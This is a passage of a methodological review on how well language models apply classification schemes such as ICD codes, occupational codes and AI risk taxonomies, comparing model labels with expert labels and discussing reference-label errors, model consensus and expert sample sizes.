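Training on coded records helps a lot, mostly for common codes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) compares small models before and after such training on an older part of the MIMIC records. Qwen3-4B, with instructions only, had a micro F1 of 10.0 on the 50 most common codes and 3.0 on the full set. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 69.4 and 36.3 after training. Its macro F1 on the full set was only 10.1, so it had learned very little about most codes. PLM-ICD, a conventional classifier trained for this task, was slightly worse on the 50 most common codes (68.1) but much better on the full set, with a micro F1 of 59.7 and a macro F1 of 28.3.

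The model in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) was trained on synthetic patient records. It had high recall at every level of ICD-10 but lower precision, because it tended to propose too many codes. Expert reviewers found that the model often identified the clinical situation correctly even when its exact code was wrong. Its suggestions may still help a human coder, but the study did not measure whether they save time.

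Scores are higher when the text is short or the range of possible codes narrow:

- In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), a trained classifier proposes ten category-level codes for a short diagnosis phrase, and the system consults a language model for about a third of the phrases. The first choice was right for 83.2%.
- *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* covers heart and lung symptoms only. On 500 notes, scored at category level, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had an F1 of 0.87 and the older Llama 3.3-70B 0.69.
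- De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, used the primary-care classification ICPC-2, which has about 1,300 categories, and 437 phrases that Brazilian users had typed into a search engine for codes. Of 33 models, the best was GPT-4.5, with an F1 of 0.87.

In the primary-care test, the models chose from a list of up to 200 search results. Taking the first result without a language model gave an F1 of 0.80, and the best of the 33 models scored seven points higher. OPERAG's model improved on its own search step by about as much. A perfect search engine would have raised the models' scores by at most four points, according to de Almeida and colleagues. Most of the remaining errors came from how the models chose from the list, and they often picked a code when none on the list fitted.

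A trained classifier can fail badly on a different kind of text, as the occupation tools did. PLM-ICD was trained on hospital records, and its exact F1 was 24.8 on Yuan and colleagues' outpatient notes. Claude 3 Haiku scored 41.6 with a one-line prompt and no additional training. They then trained Claude 3 Haiku on 67 notes, and the effect depended on the answer format. F1 rose from 40.6 to 56.9 when the model had to write each code followed by its description, but fell from 32.7 to zero when it had to write the code alone.

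Detailed rules plus step-by-step reasoning helped only the stronger model, raising an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.8 to 55.6 but lowering Claude 3 Haiku from 41.6 to 27.2. Yuan and colleagues also used software to collect the siblings and cousins of each proposed code, along with codes cross-referenced in the official index, and had the model choose again from that list. This raised Claude 3 Haiku's score by up to 16 points. The second choice corrects mistakes low in the tree, but it can't fix a first code in the wrong chapter unless a cross-reference leads to the right one.

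### Near misses are a minority

How much that second look can help depends on how many errors are near misses. Yuan and colleagues call the share substantial, but for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accepting any code within two levels of the correct one recovers only about a fifth of the missing F1 points.

Chen, Hsu and Chen sorted the errors of six trained classifiers on 19,827 MIMIC-IV admissions. For PLM-ICD, the best of the six, 11% of errors were near misses and 28% were confusions between chapters, the broadest divisions of the scheme. Another 33% were unnecessary codes, and the rest were codes missed completely or unrelated to the patient's condition. The share of near misses hardly differed among the six classifiers. These are not instruction-following language models, but errors across branches outnumber errors within them, as on the manifestos.

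The same study tested how missing codes affect hospital payments. In many countries, hospitals receive a fixed payment for each admission, set by a payment group derived from the diagnosis codes. The researchers picked 20 codes that appeared in expensive admissions or carried a lot of money overall. They deleted each one wherever it was a secondary diagnosis and recalculated the payment group under the US rules. For 14 of the 20 codes, this never changed the group. Removing the code for acute kidney failure changed it in 3.6% of admissions, and removing the one for anaemia after heavy bleeding changed it in 8.6%. An insurer could therefore tolerate many missing secondary codes that would distort a count of how common a disease is. The test left out main diagnoses, which matter more for payment.

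An average score can also overstate how well a hospital's coding system handles difficult cases. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes a trained classifier that suggests codes to hospital coders. Its F1 was 71% on 50,000 test episodes, but 58% without the many routine kidney dialysis visits, which are easy to code.

### AI laws: six documents, then a thousand

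Researchers have also used language models to sort material about AI, mostly with the taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a group that catalogues risks from AI. The taxonomy has 7 domains, such as discrimination and malicious use, and 24 subdomains. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues applied it to AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of the documents come from the United States. A language model rates how well each document covers each subdomain, so one law can have many labels.

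The team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had it classify more than 950 documents. CSET's summary of the pilot does not report how closely any of the models agreed with the reviewers. The April 2026 update (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, CSET) extended the method to over 1,000 documents and added new taxonomies, including ones for the stages of an AI system's life and for legislative status. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which displays the results, a systematic validation is still under way, with spot-checks in the meantime.

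Six documents can help to rule out a bad model, but they provide almost no information about rare categories. If 5% of documents cover a subdomain, there is a 74% chance that none of the six does, and then nobody can tell whether the model would find it. This directly affects one of the project's findings, a list of neglected subjects with AI welfare and multi-agent risks at the bottom.

The pilot's most covered subdomain, "governance failure" (the risk that rules and oversight for AI prove inadequate), has a different problem. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that the model's understanding of this category is too poor for the finding to be usable. The current page on risk subdomains warns more generally that the model overestimates coverage in texts that use the language of governance, as laws routinely do.

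An error of this kind doesn't average out over a thousand documents. Suppose 30% of them discuss governance failure, 40% discuss privacy, and the model finds them all. If it also wrongly adds governance failure to a fifth of the other documents, that subject's measured share becomes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44%, which puts it above privacy at 40%. Adding more documents would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

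### AI incidents: ten reports and two reviewers

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sorts them with a version of Claude Sonnet. In one request, the model summarises an incident and assigns its domain, subdomain and cause. In a second, it rates how severe each of ten kinds of harm was. The second request includes only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

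The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the tool more formally. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research and eight models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers worked independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. For the two ordered scales, severity and risk level under the EU's AI Act, the team used a weighted kappa that squares the distance between labels, so a miss by two steps counts four times as much as a miss by one.

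The reviewers' own agreement was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the legal risk level. Several models scored above 0.31 on severity with the original prompt, but this is a weak result because severity is the scale on which the reviewers agreed least. On the legal risk level, four of the eight models had a negative kappa, which is worse than chance. On domains and subdomains, the hierarchical part of the scheme, most models were close to the human figure. Those that fell short on subdomains did so by about ten percentage points, a difference of one incident.

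The team then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and propose clearer instructions for the legal scale. With all five suggestions in the prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer across repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. But the suggestions came from disagreements on the same ten incidents used for the test, so some of the gain may be specific to those incidents. The team plans to set aside other human-reviewed incidents for checking.

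The baseline is also low because it compares the two reviewers with each other, while the models are compared with the consensus, which usually contains fewer errors. With only ten incidents, chance can affect the scores a lot. If a model matches eight of ten domain labels, the 95% interval for its true rate is 49% to 94%.

### The fields side by side

| Material | Categories at the lowest level | Text to classify | Expert-labelled test | Test texts per category |
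|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos | 56 | one sentence or less | 150,000 sentences | 2,679 |
| Job entries | 390 | about ten words | 36,062 entries | 92 |
| Hospital diagnoses | 7,942 in the test, 72,000 in the scheme | often over 2,000 words | 19,827 admissions | 2.5 |
| AI incidents | 24 | one or more reports | 10 incidents | 0.4 |
| AI laws and standards | 24 | a whole document | 6 documents | 0.25 |

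The last column understates the evidence for diagnoses and laws, where one text can carry many labels. The two AI taxonomies have the fewest categories and by far the least testing. In the ten-incident test, at least 14 of the 24 subdomains were not the label for any incident. The occupation and manifesto results give a close estimate of how often the models match the labels, though they could be wrong about what the labels mean.

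The number of categories does not by itself explain low scores. Models choosing from 1,300 primary care codes did far better than OPERAG did with the 390 in ISCO-88. This is because a phrase typed into a code search usually names the condition, while a job description such as "manager, trading company" leaves out information the coder needs. Long texts are difficult for a different reason, since the model has to find every diagnosis in a discharge summary and leave out everything that coders would not record.

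The reference labels can also rest on information that the model never had. AsiaLymph's coders may have looked up employers, and the manifesto coders read the surrounding paragraph. Yuan and colleagues object that the codes in the MIMIC records cover a patient's whole stay, while the notes come from intensive care, so some codes have no support in the text. The incident test avoided this problem because its reviewers followed the same instructions as the models and were told to use only the reports. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the disagreements between models and reviewers in that test, but ten incidents produced too few disagreements to identify the cause.

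## When the model and the experts disagree, who is right?

In the accuracy figures for manifestos, jobs and diagnoses, a model's answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the reference label, but the reference label is sometimes wrong. How much this matters depends on how often the experts make mistakes and on whether the model makes mistakes on the same texts.

### Scoring against a flawed reference

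Suppose experts answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 texts and get 800 right. A model that got all 1,000 right would agree with the experts on those 800, so it would score 80% when measured against them. A model can score higher only by repeating some of the experts' mistakes.

If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the experts', then

agreement = *m* × *e* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *e*)

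where *m* is the share of texts the model gets right and *e* the share the experts get right. The second term is there because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. A model that is right 90% of the time would agree with these experts on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of texts. The table compares it with a weaker model that often makes the experts' mistakes.

| Model | Right, where experts are right (800 texts) | Right, where experts are wrong (200 texts) | Truly right | Score against the experts |
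|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| A, unrelated mistakes | 720 | 180 | 90% | 74% |
| B, many shared mistakes | 650 | 70 | 72% | 78% |

Model B scores higher than model A because it repeats 130 of the experts' 200 mistakes.

A researcher who knows the experts' error rate can try to correct for it by solving the formula for *m*:

*m* = (agreement − (1 − *e*)) / (2*e* − 1)

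This gives the true 90% for model A, but 97% for model B, which is right on only 72% of texts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out a fuller version, with separate error rates for the two answers, and states that it requires the model's label to be unrelated to the human's among texts with the same true answer. That condition is hard to check without knowing the true answers, and there is reason to doubt it. Human labelling errors are structured and predictable, according to the research that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds on, and a phrase that misleads a person can also mislead a model.

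The replacement test from Omar and colleagues can't detect shared mistakes either, because a mistake that all the annotators make counts as part of the signal the model should preserve.

### A blind comparison of people and models

Finding out who is right requires judging both sides by the same standard. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, did this with 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had written to an AI assistant. Their codebook sorts what teachers want into 6 domains, 19 categories and 72 items, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning". A message can get several items or none.

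Three people, whose training in education ranged from an undergraduate minor to a doctorate, coded the messages. They first practised together for three rounds and wrote a protocol for borderline cases. Five models then coded the messages one at a time, using the full codebook and the definitions the coders had written.

In the usual analysis, the models agree with people less than people agree with each other. On the roughly 285 messages that all three people coded, the average Jaccard overlap between two people was 0.52, while between models and people it was 0.30. Liu and colleagues calculate overlap on the 72 items, so two neighbouring items in the same domain count as a complete miss. The people also had an advantage because they had discussed and settled borderline cases together, without the models.

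Another education researcher, who had a doctorate and had taught in schools but had no part in the coding, then acted as verifier. For each of 855 pairs, the verifier saw two sets of codes for the same message, without knowing who had produced them, and chose the better set, both or neither. In 555 pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The verifier chose one set over the other in 515 of these, preferring the person's in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%). The 95% interval for the human share is 47% to 56%, so the verifier showed no clear preference.

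The models differed a great deal, however.

| Model | Overlap with human coders | Verifier preferred the model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% | 49–69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% | 48–68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 39–59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% | 30–50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% | 28–47% |

The overall near tie between people and models therefore depends on which models were included. The three stronger models together won 171 of 310 decisions (55%), and the two weaker ones won 79 of 205 (39%).

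Liu and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into one strength score per coder. The difference between two scores determines the chance that the verifier prefers one coder to the other. Claude Opus scored 0.351, the best human coder 0.288 and GPT-4o −0.524. The verifier would thus prefer Opus to the best human coder only about 52% of the time, but to GPT-4o about 71% of the time.

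The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. Overlap with the human coders separated the three stronger models from the two weaker ones, so it was a rough guide for choosing a model, but it failed as a way to compare models with people. The gap between 0.30 and 0.52 suggests that the models code much worse than people, yet the verifier found no such difference.

### Codes that people under-use

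For each code, Liu and colleagues also counted how often the verifier endorsed it when it appeared in only one of the two sets. They found four patterns in which side the verifier favoured, and the table gives one example of each.

| Pattern | Example | Endorsed when a person assigned it | Endorsed when a model assigned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and models mostly agree | Special Education | 64% | 64% |
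| People agree with one another, but the verifier favours the models | English Language Arts Skills | 30% | 61% |
| People and models rarely agree, and the verifier favours the models | Inquiry and Deep Questions | 23% | 65% |
| People and models rarely agree, and the verifier favours the people | Tiered Scaffolding | 86% | 27% |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with standard practice. The overlap between human coders on that code was 0.48, which would normally suggest that they shared a sound understanding of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared a habit of applying the code too narrowly. "Entire Lesson Planning" shows the same pattern, with 32% for people and 56% for models. The fourth pattern covers 15 codes and involves teaching purposes that the message doesn't state, such as whether a test is meant to grade pupils at the end of a unit or help them learn during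 it.

People also under-reported features in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026). Two people checked each of 567 descriptions of rituals for six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing in unison. On average, the coders wrongly reported a feature in 4% of the texts without it but missed it in 51% of the texts that had it. Most of the models instead reported features that were not there. It is easier to overlook an item on a long list than to invent one, so some disagreements between models and people may arise because the person forgot a code.

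The findings for individual codes are weaker than the overall result. The median code has only 18 disputed cases. If nine came from each side and the verifier endorsed six of one side's nine, the 95% interval for that side's endorsement rate would run from 35% to 88%. With more than 70 codes, some will show large gaps between models and people by chance. For "Unit Planning", the verifier endorsed 79% of the models' uses and none of the people's, but there were only three uses by people.

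The verifier also judged whole sets, so a code could get credit because another code in the same set was convincing. The three stronger models assigned 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people. A verifier who preferred sets with more codes would favour the models on the codes that people had left out.

The biggest limitation is that the study used only one verifier. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the coders. They also accept that their results show that agreement and quality can diverge, not that the human coding was wrong. A sceptic could call the verifier a fourth coder with their own habits. The study also covers only one codebook and one platform, so its lists of which codes to automate and which to leave to people need testing on new messages.

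### Messages with a known answer

A few tasks have a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) used Twitter messages by politicians in 11 countries and asked which of two parties the writer belonged to. The correct answer was the politician's party.

The American test had 500 messages, half from each party. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got 93.4% right. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields averaged 83.0%, and their majority vote was right 86.0% of the time. The most common answer among ten crowd workers was right 85.4% of the time.

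If Törnberg had used the experts' majority vote as the reference, as evaluations normally do, GPT-4 could have scored at most 92.6%, and would have scored about 81% if its mistakes were unrelated to the experts'. The experts' vote would have scored 100% by definition, so GPT-4 would have looked less accurate than the experts even though it was the most accurate coder in the study.

The task differs from applying a codebook, though, because a party is a fact about the writer that a reader has to guess from clues. One message praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month, and two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat wrote it. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and explained that support for people with Down syndrome can go with opposition to abortion. Knowing many such associations helps with guessing, but it may not help a coder follow a rule that puts farm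 subsidies under "social groups". The task also had only two categories, which were equal in size.

The messages were public before GPT-4 existed, so its training data may include some of them along with the writers' names. Törnberg ran a similar analysis on randomly selected users, whose party is not public, to check whether the model performed similarly.

A study could test occupation coding this way by linking job descriptions to employers' records of staff numbers and required qualifications. No such test is possible for manifesto coding, because no outside record shows which codes are correct.

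### Reopening only the disputes

Where no such record exists, researchers often ask people to recheck the cases where the model and the reference differ. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people did this for two collections of summaries labeled for whether they make claims their sources don't support. They reviewed all 41 conflicts in one collection and the first 100 of 242 in the other, and agreed with each other on 88% and 83% of them, respectively. Every model's measured accuracy rose under the new labels.

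The method favours the models, because reviewers never re-examine the mistakes a model shares with the reference. Model B in the example above disagrees with the experts on 220 texts. Perfect reviewers would find the experts right on 150 of these and the model right on 70. The model's score would rise from 78% to 85%, although it is right on only 72% of texts, because the 130 mistakes it shares with the experts would stay in the reference as correct answers.

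Adding a sample of texts on which everyone agrees reduces this problem. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two automatic judges. A human annotator, who did not see the original labels, reviewed every item in a 990-item subset that at least one judge got wrong under those labels, plus a control sample that both got right. The corrections moved the comparison in favour of GPT-6 Astra by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another. Shifts of that size can reorder systems that score within a few points of each other.

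The outcome also depends on which disputes are reviewed and who reviews them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index of how much AI could affect different occupations. While the index was being developed, four people and three language models compared its labels with those of an older benchmark. The paper warns against reading much into the result, because the team had tended to choose cases where its own label had a visible advantage. The judging models also used the same scoring rules as the models that made the index, so their approval might show only that the labels match a 2026 model's judgement. A stronger test would draw disputes at random and use reviewers with experience in the occupations concerned. Liu and colleagues' comparison comes closer to this, since it used a stratified random sample, hid the source of each label and had a verifier who knew the field.

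### Steadier judgement or shared bias?

In several studies, models agree with one another more than people do. An appendix to *Essential-Web v1.0* describes how Essential AI had six people label 1,150 web pages by subject, type, depth of reasoning and educational level. The average kappa was about 0.46 between two people, about 0.64 between people and the two models, and 0.81 between the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each of the six people agreed more with the models than with the other people. Essential AI gives this as its reason for using language models as reference annotators.

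One explanation is that the models are more consistent. People lose concentration or interpret a rule differently from one day to the next, and if these lapses are random, a person will agree with a careful coder more often than with someone who also makes them. The other explanation is that the models learned from similar texts and share the same assumptions, so they would agree with one another even where those assumptions are wrong.

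Simple arithmetic can help to tell the two apart. Suppose there are two equally common categories and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. The kappa between two coders with accuracies *a* and *b* is then (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1). It follows that

kappa between people and models = √(kappa among people × kappa among models)

For the web pages, this predicts √(0.46 × 0.81) = 0.61, close to the observed 0.64. The result fits the idea that the models use the same signal as people but apply it more consistently. It's only a rough check, since the web page labels had more than two categories, and it can't detect a mistake that people and models both make.

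*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) is a contrasting case. Seven raters read 90 research questions in astronomy, along with later papers, and decided whether the papers had answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or not addressed it. The kappa between the two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, was only 0.17. Between two advanced models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 0.60. The formula predicts a kappa of about 0.32 between people and these models, but it was 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the non-expert. The models therefore seem to share something that the people don't, though with 90 questions this could be due to chance.

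Some of that agreement may come from a shared default. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had an even higher kappa, 0.71, but they agreed partly because both almost never chose the label "answered" (2 and 4 times, compared with 25 for GPT-4.1). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used all the labels and still gave the same one for 67 of the 90 questions.

Label names may also play a part. When Mao replaced them with neutral codes and kept the definitions, GPT-4.1's kappa with its own earlier answers was 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when the prompt stayed the same. Models that associate similar things with a word like "answered" could agree with each other without following the definition. Mao concludes that the categories are too vague for anyone to apply consistently. Comparing the models only with each other would have given a reliability of 0.60, about three times what the comparison with people supports.

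In Liu and colleagues' study, the overlap between people and models (0.30) was lower than the overlap among people (0.52) or between pairs of models (0.37 to 0.68). If the models applied the same criteria as people, only more consistently, the overlap between people and models should fall between the other two. The people and the models evidently each had their own conventions. Random variation in the models can't account for this, because four of the five coded the messages a second time and reached a kappa of at least 0.87 with their earlier answers.

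Models do not always agree with one another, either. The average kappa among Goodall and colleagues' seven models was 0.23, compared with 0.57 for the human coders, and the models interpreted the same ambiguous passages differently. Some of the models were very small, which probably lowered the average.

The choice of measure can also determine which side looks more consistent. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to build their own taxonomies and sort research papers into them. On a score that measures only whether the same papers are grouped together, models matched the published expert taxonomy better (36%) than two human annotators matched each other (23%). A score that compares the category names along each paper's path gave the opposite result, with 28% for the models and 51% for the two people.

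When a model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, that agreement supports only a modest claim. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a project on recognising car features in text, kappa was 0.68 between a model and people and 0.64 between two people. The human figure comes from the 108 tasks that two people both did, while the model repeated all 1,301. The paper concludes only that the model is as reliable as one more annotator.

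### Texts that divide everyone

When a model and the experts disagree, there may be no single right answer. Nakamura and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between models and people to texts and rules that allow more than one reading. In their 14 political science tasks, the texts that divided the three human coders also divided the 13 models and a separate group of 165 crowd workers.

That pattern does not prove ambiguity, because everyone could also disagree about a text that is hard but has one correct answer. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers clarified an underspecified codebook, agreement rose among people and between people and capable models, so the old rules must have caused some of the disagreement.

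Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders to models on quality alone when both have the same instructions. The conclusion is limited to that condition, and the codebooks may have been easier for models to follow because GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped to write them. The coders also worked outside their specialities and without consulting other information. A Manifesto Project coder who knows a country's politics and reads the whole programme has knowledge that the codebook doesn't contain.

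### Consensus and confidence

If people can't say for certain which labels are right, agreement among models might indicate which ones are safe to accept. Liu and colleagues counted how many of the five models chose each code, then checked how often a human coder had also assigned it.

| Number of models that assigned the code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coder also assigned it | 12.2% | 22.4% | 31.4% | 48.5% | 63.0% |

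Human endorsement rises at every step, so consensus is informative. But people disagreed with more than a third of the unanimous codes, and 32% of the codes that people chose were not assigned by any model. The table measures agreement with coders whose judgement the verifier often rejected, so it shows when a person would probably have assigned the same code, not whether that code is right.

A unanimous vote is weaker evidence when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If one text in ten misleads all five in the same way, and their other mistakes are unrelated, each model can still be right 80% of the time, but a unanimous answer is right only 83% of the time. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, jointly estimates whether the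 current label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, so repeated agreement does not automatically count as evidence that the label is right.

A model can also report how confident it is in each code, but the same score means different things from different models. Across the five models, human coders agreed with 66% of codes given a confidence of at least 0.9 and 29% of those below 0.7. For Claude Opus, agreement rose from 17% in the lowest confidence band to 83% in the highest. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave over 91% of its codes a confidence of 0.7 or more, and between 0.5 and 0.9 its confidence was almost unrelated to agreement. GPT-4o never reported more than 0.9, so a project that accepted only codes above that level would reject all of its codes.

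How consistently a model answers is another sign of whether it is right. Goodall and colleagues ran four models ten times on each task. When more than 90% of the runs agreed, the most frequent answer matched the expert's label 81% of the time, against 68% when half or fewer agreed. This link was clearest for the better models and absent for the smallest, Llama 3.2. Even the better models can repeat the same wrong answer, as Qwen Flash did on the manifesto sentences.

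Human confidence was no better a guide in Mao's study. The professional annotators' kappa with the GPT-4.1 judge was 0.11 on the 31 questions where they were most certain, compared with 0.26 on all 90 questions.

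## How much expert checking does a set of model labels need?

Researchers have to compare some model labels with expert ones, because models can be wrong even when they agree with one another or report high confidence. The number of comparisons they need depends on which texts the experts check and what the labels are for.

### Drawing the texts

The simplest check is to have experts label a random sample. If they label 500 texts and the model matches their labels on 70%, its accuracy on the whole corpus is probably between 66% and 74%. A random sample is far less useful for checking rare leaf categories. The rarest code in the pool behind Li and Fang's benchmark makes up 0.08% of the sentences. Two thirds of random samples of 500 would contain no sentences with that code, and experts would have to label about 25,000 sentences to find 20 examples of it.

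Even 20 texts give only a rough estimate of the model's recall for a code. If the model labels 16 of them correctly, its recall on the sample is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 58% to 92%. With 80 correct out of 100 the interval is 71% to 87%, and with 320 out of 400 it is 76% to 84%.

The usual remedy is to sample similar numbers of texts from every category, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends, so that a few large categories don't dominate the result. *When F1 Is Not Enough* set a target of about 100 test documents per class, although one class had only 21. Sampling this way works for collections that already have labels. In a new corpus, nobody knows which texts belong to a rare code until experts have read them, but the researcher can sample texts by the label the model gave them instead.

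Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts and assigns code C to 300 of them. Experts check 100 texts from that group and 400 from the rest.

| Model's label | Texts in corpus | Texts checked | Truly C among those checked | Estimated C texts in corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 300 | 100 | 70 | 210 |
| Any other | 9,700 | 400 | 4 | 97 |

In the raw sample, the model found 70 of the 74 C texts, a recall of 95%, and 15% of the texts were C. But each checked text in the first row represents 3 texts in the corpus, and each one in the second row represents about 24. With those weights, recall falls to 210/307, or 68%, and C's share falls to 3%. Precision stays at 70% because all the texts the model labelled C are in the first row and so have the same weight.

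The corrected recall depends on just four texts. The 95% interval for C's share of the second group is 0.4% to 2.5%, so recall could be from about 46% to 85%. To narrow this range, experts would have to check more of the texts that the model assigned to other codes, starting with the codes it most often confuses with C.

Some projects check the hardest texts first. This finds errors quickly, but the results must be weighted to represent the whole corpus. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on the texts where the models disagreed most. Checking only such texts would make the model look worse than it is overall.

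### A share of the corpus or a fixed number?

Published recommendations for sample size are often percentages, and they vary. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, used human labels for about 1% of its collection, citing simulations in which 1% was enough if coders' reliability exceeded 0.7. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends 5% to 10%.

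No fixed percentage suits every corpus, because sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of texts checked. A random sample of 1,000 texts measures a share of 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points, whether the corpus has 50,000 texts or five million. One percent of a small corpus is far too little. In simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a 1% sample contained 20 items, about three of them in the category of interest, and the estimated accuracy on that category was typically off by 0.3.

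*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) suggests having experts check a few hundred documents, spread across the categories, to choose between models. ISCO-88 has 390 unit groups, so that is about one document per group, which is enough to compare models on major groups but not on single occupations. Checking 20 per unit group would take 7,800 documents.

### Developing on some texts and testing on others

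Researchers also use expert labels to improve the set-up, but a score on texts that shaped the prompt tends to be too high. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tries each on a different 200 texts. The best score will be about 75% on average, through luck alone. Trying all ten on the same texts makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

McLaren and colleagues recommend three separate sets of labelled texts. The researcher takes examples for the prompt from the first, compares models and prompts on the second, and runs the final set-up once on the third. Two sets are enough if the model gets the human coders' codebook unchanged.

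A disagreement on the development texts can come from an unclear codebook, a careless reference label, a badly built prompt or the model itself. Changing one of these at a time shows which is responsible. It makes sense to settle the codebook and the reference labels before trying prompts and models, because a new codebook or new coders can change the reference labels and make earlier scores incomparable with later ones. Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025), in *Introducing HALC*, add that unless researchers document their revisions, nobody can tell afterwards which change helped.

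Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, show why every variable needs its own test. They used GPT-4 for 27 yes-or-no labelling tasks from social science articles, revising the prompts on 250 texts per task and testing them on 1,000 others. The data were in password-protected archives, so the model had probably not seen them in training. Median accuracy was 0.85, but precision or recall was below 0.5 in nine tasks. Two tasks on the same political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81. A good result for one category is therefore weak evidence about neighbouring categories in a taxonomy.

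### Choices that change the score

To test how much ordinary choices matter, such as which model to use, McLaren and colleagues ran six open models from 2024 and 2025 on four kinds of political text, with the same hardware and prompt templates. The tasks were rating speakers' approval in EU Council debates, judging how near or distant European Parliament speeches make climate change seem, classifying the tone of economic news, and sorting New Zealand parliamentary speeches into eight manifesto topics. Average macro F1 differed by more than 0.15 between the best and worst models, and a different model came first on each task.

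Common prompting advice did not consistently improve scores. Adding examples raised DeepSeek R1's average by about 0.05 but lowered the averages of the two strongest models, GPT OSS and Qwen 3, by 0.04 and 0.03. On the climate task, telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its score from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.64. The same instruction to reason step by step cut DeepSeek R1's score on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47.

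Some of these swings may be noise, since each condition ran only once. The climate task is nested, and only 10.8% of its 1,037 sentences mention environmental impacts. That leaves about 112 sentences for the second question and 45 for the third, with about 15 in the smaller class. A few changed answers in such small samples can move macro F1 a lot. The manifesto task is much easier than labeling with a full taxonomy, because the researchers used eight broad topics instead of 44 detailed ones to keep the prompt short.

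McLaren and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the model first, then try adding examples, and test different prompt styles only if the results are still poor. They also recommend that papers report the model's exact version, the full prompt, the sampling settings, and the number and source of any examples.

### Stopping at a higher level

If the test shows that a model's leaves are unreliable, a project can keep the leaf where it is probably right and report only the parent category elsewhere. Suppose a model codes 1,000 job entries and gets 60% right at four digits. Among the 600 answers with the highest confidence, 80% are right. Among the other 400, 30% are right at four digits and 65% at three. Reporting only three digits for those 400 raises the number of labels that are right at the level reported from 600 to 740 (480 + 260). However, coverage, the share of entries with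 a full code, falls to 60%.

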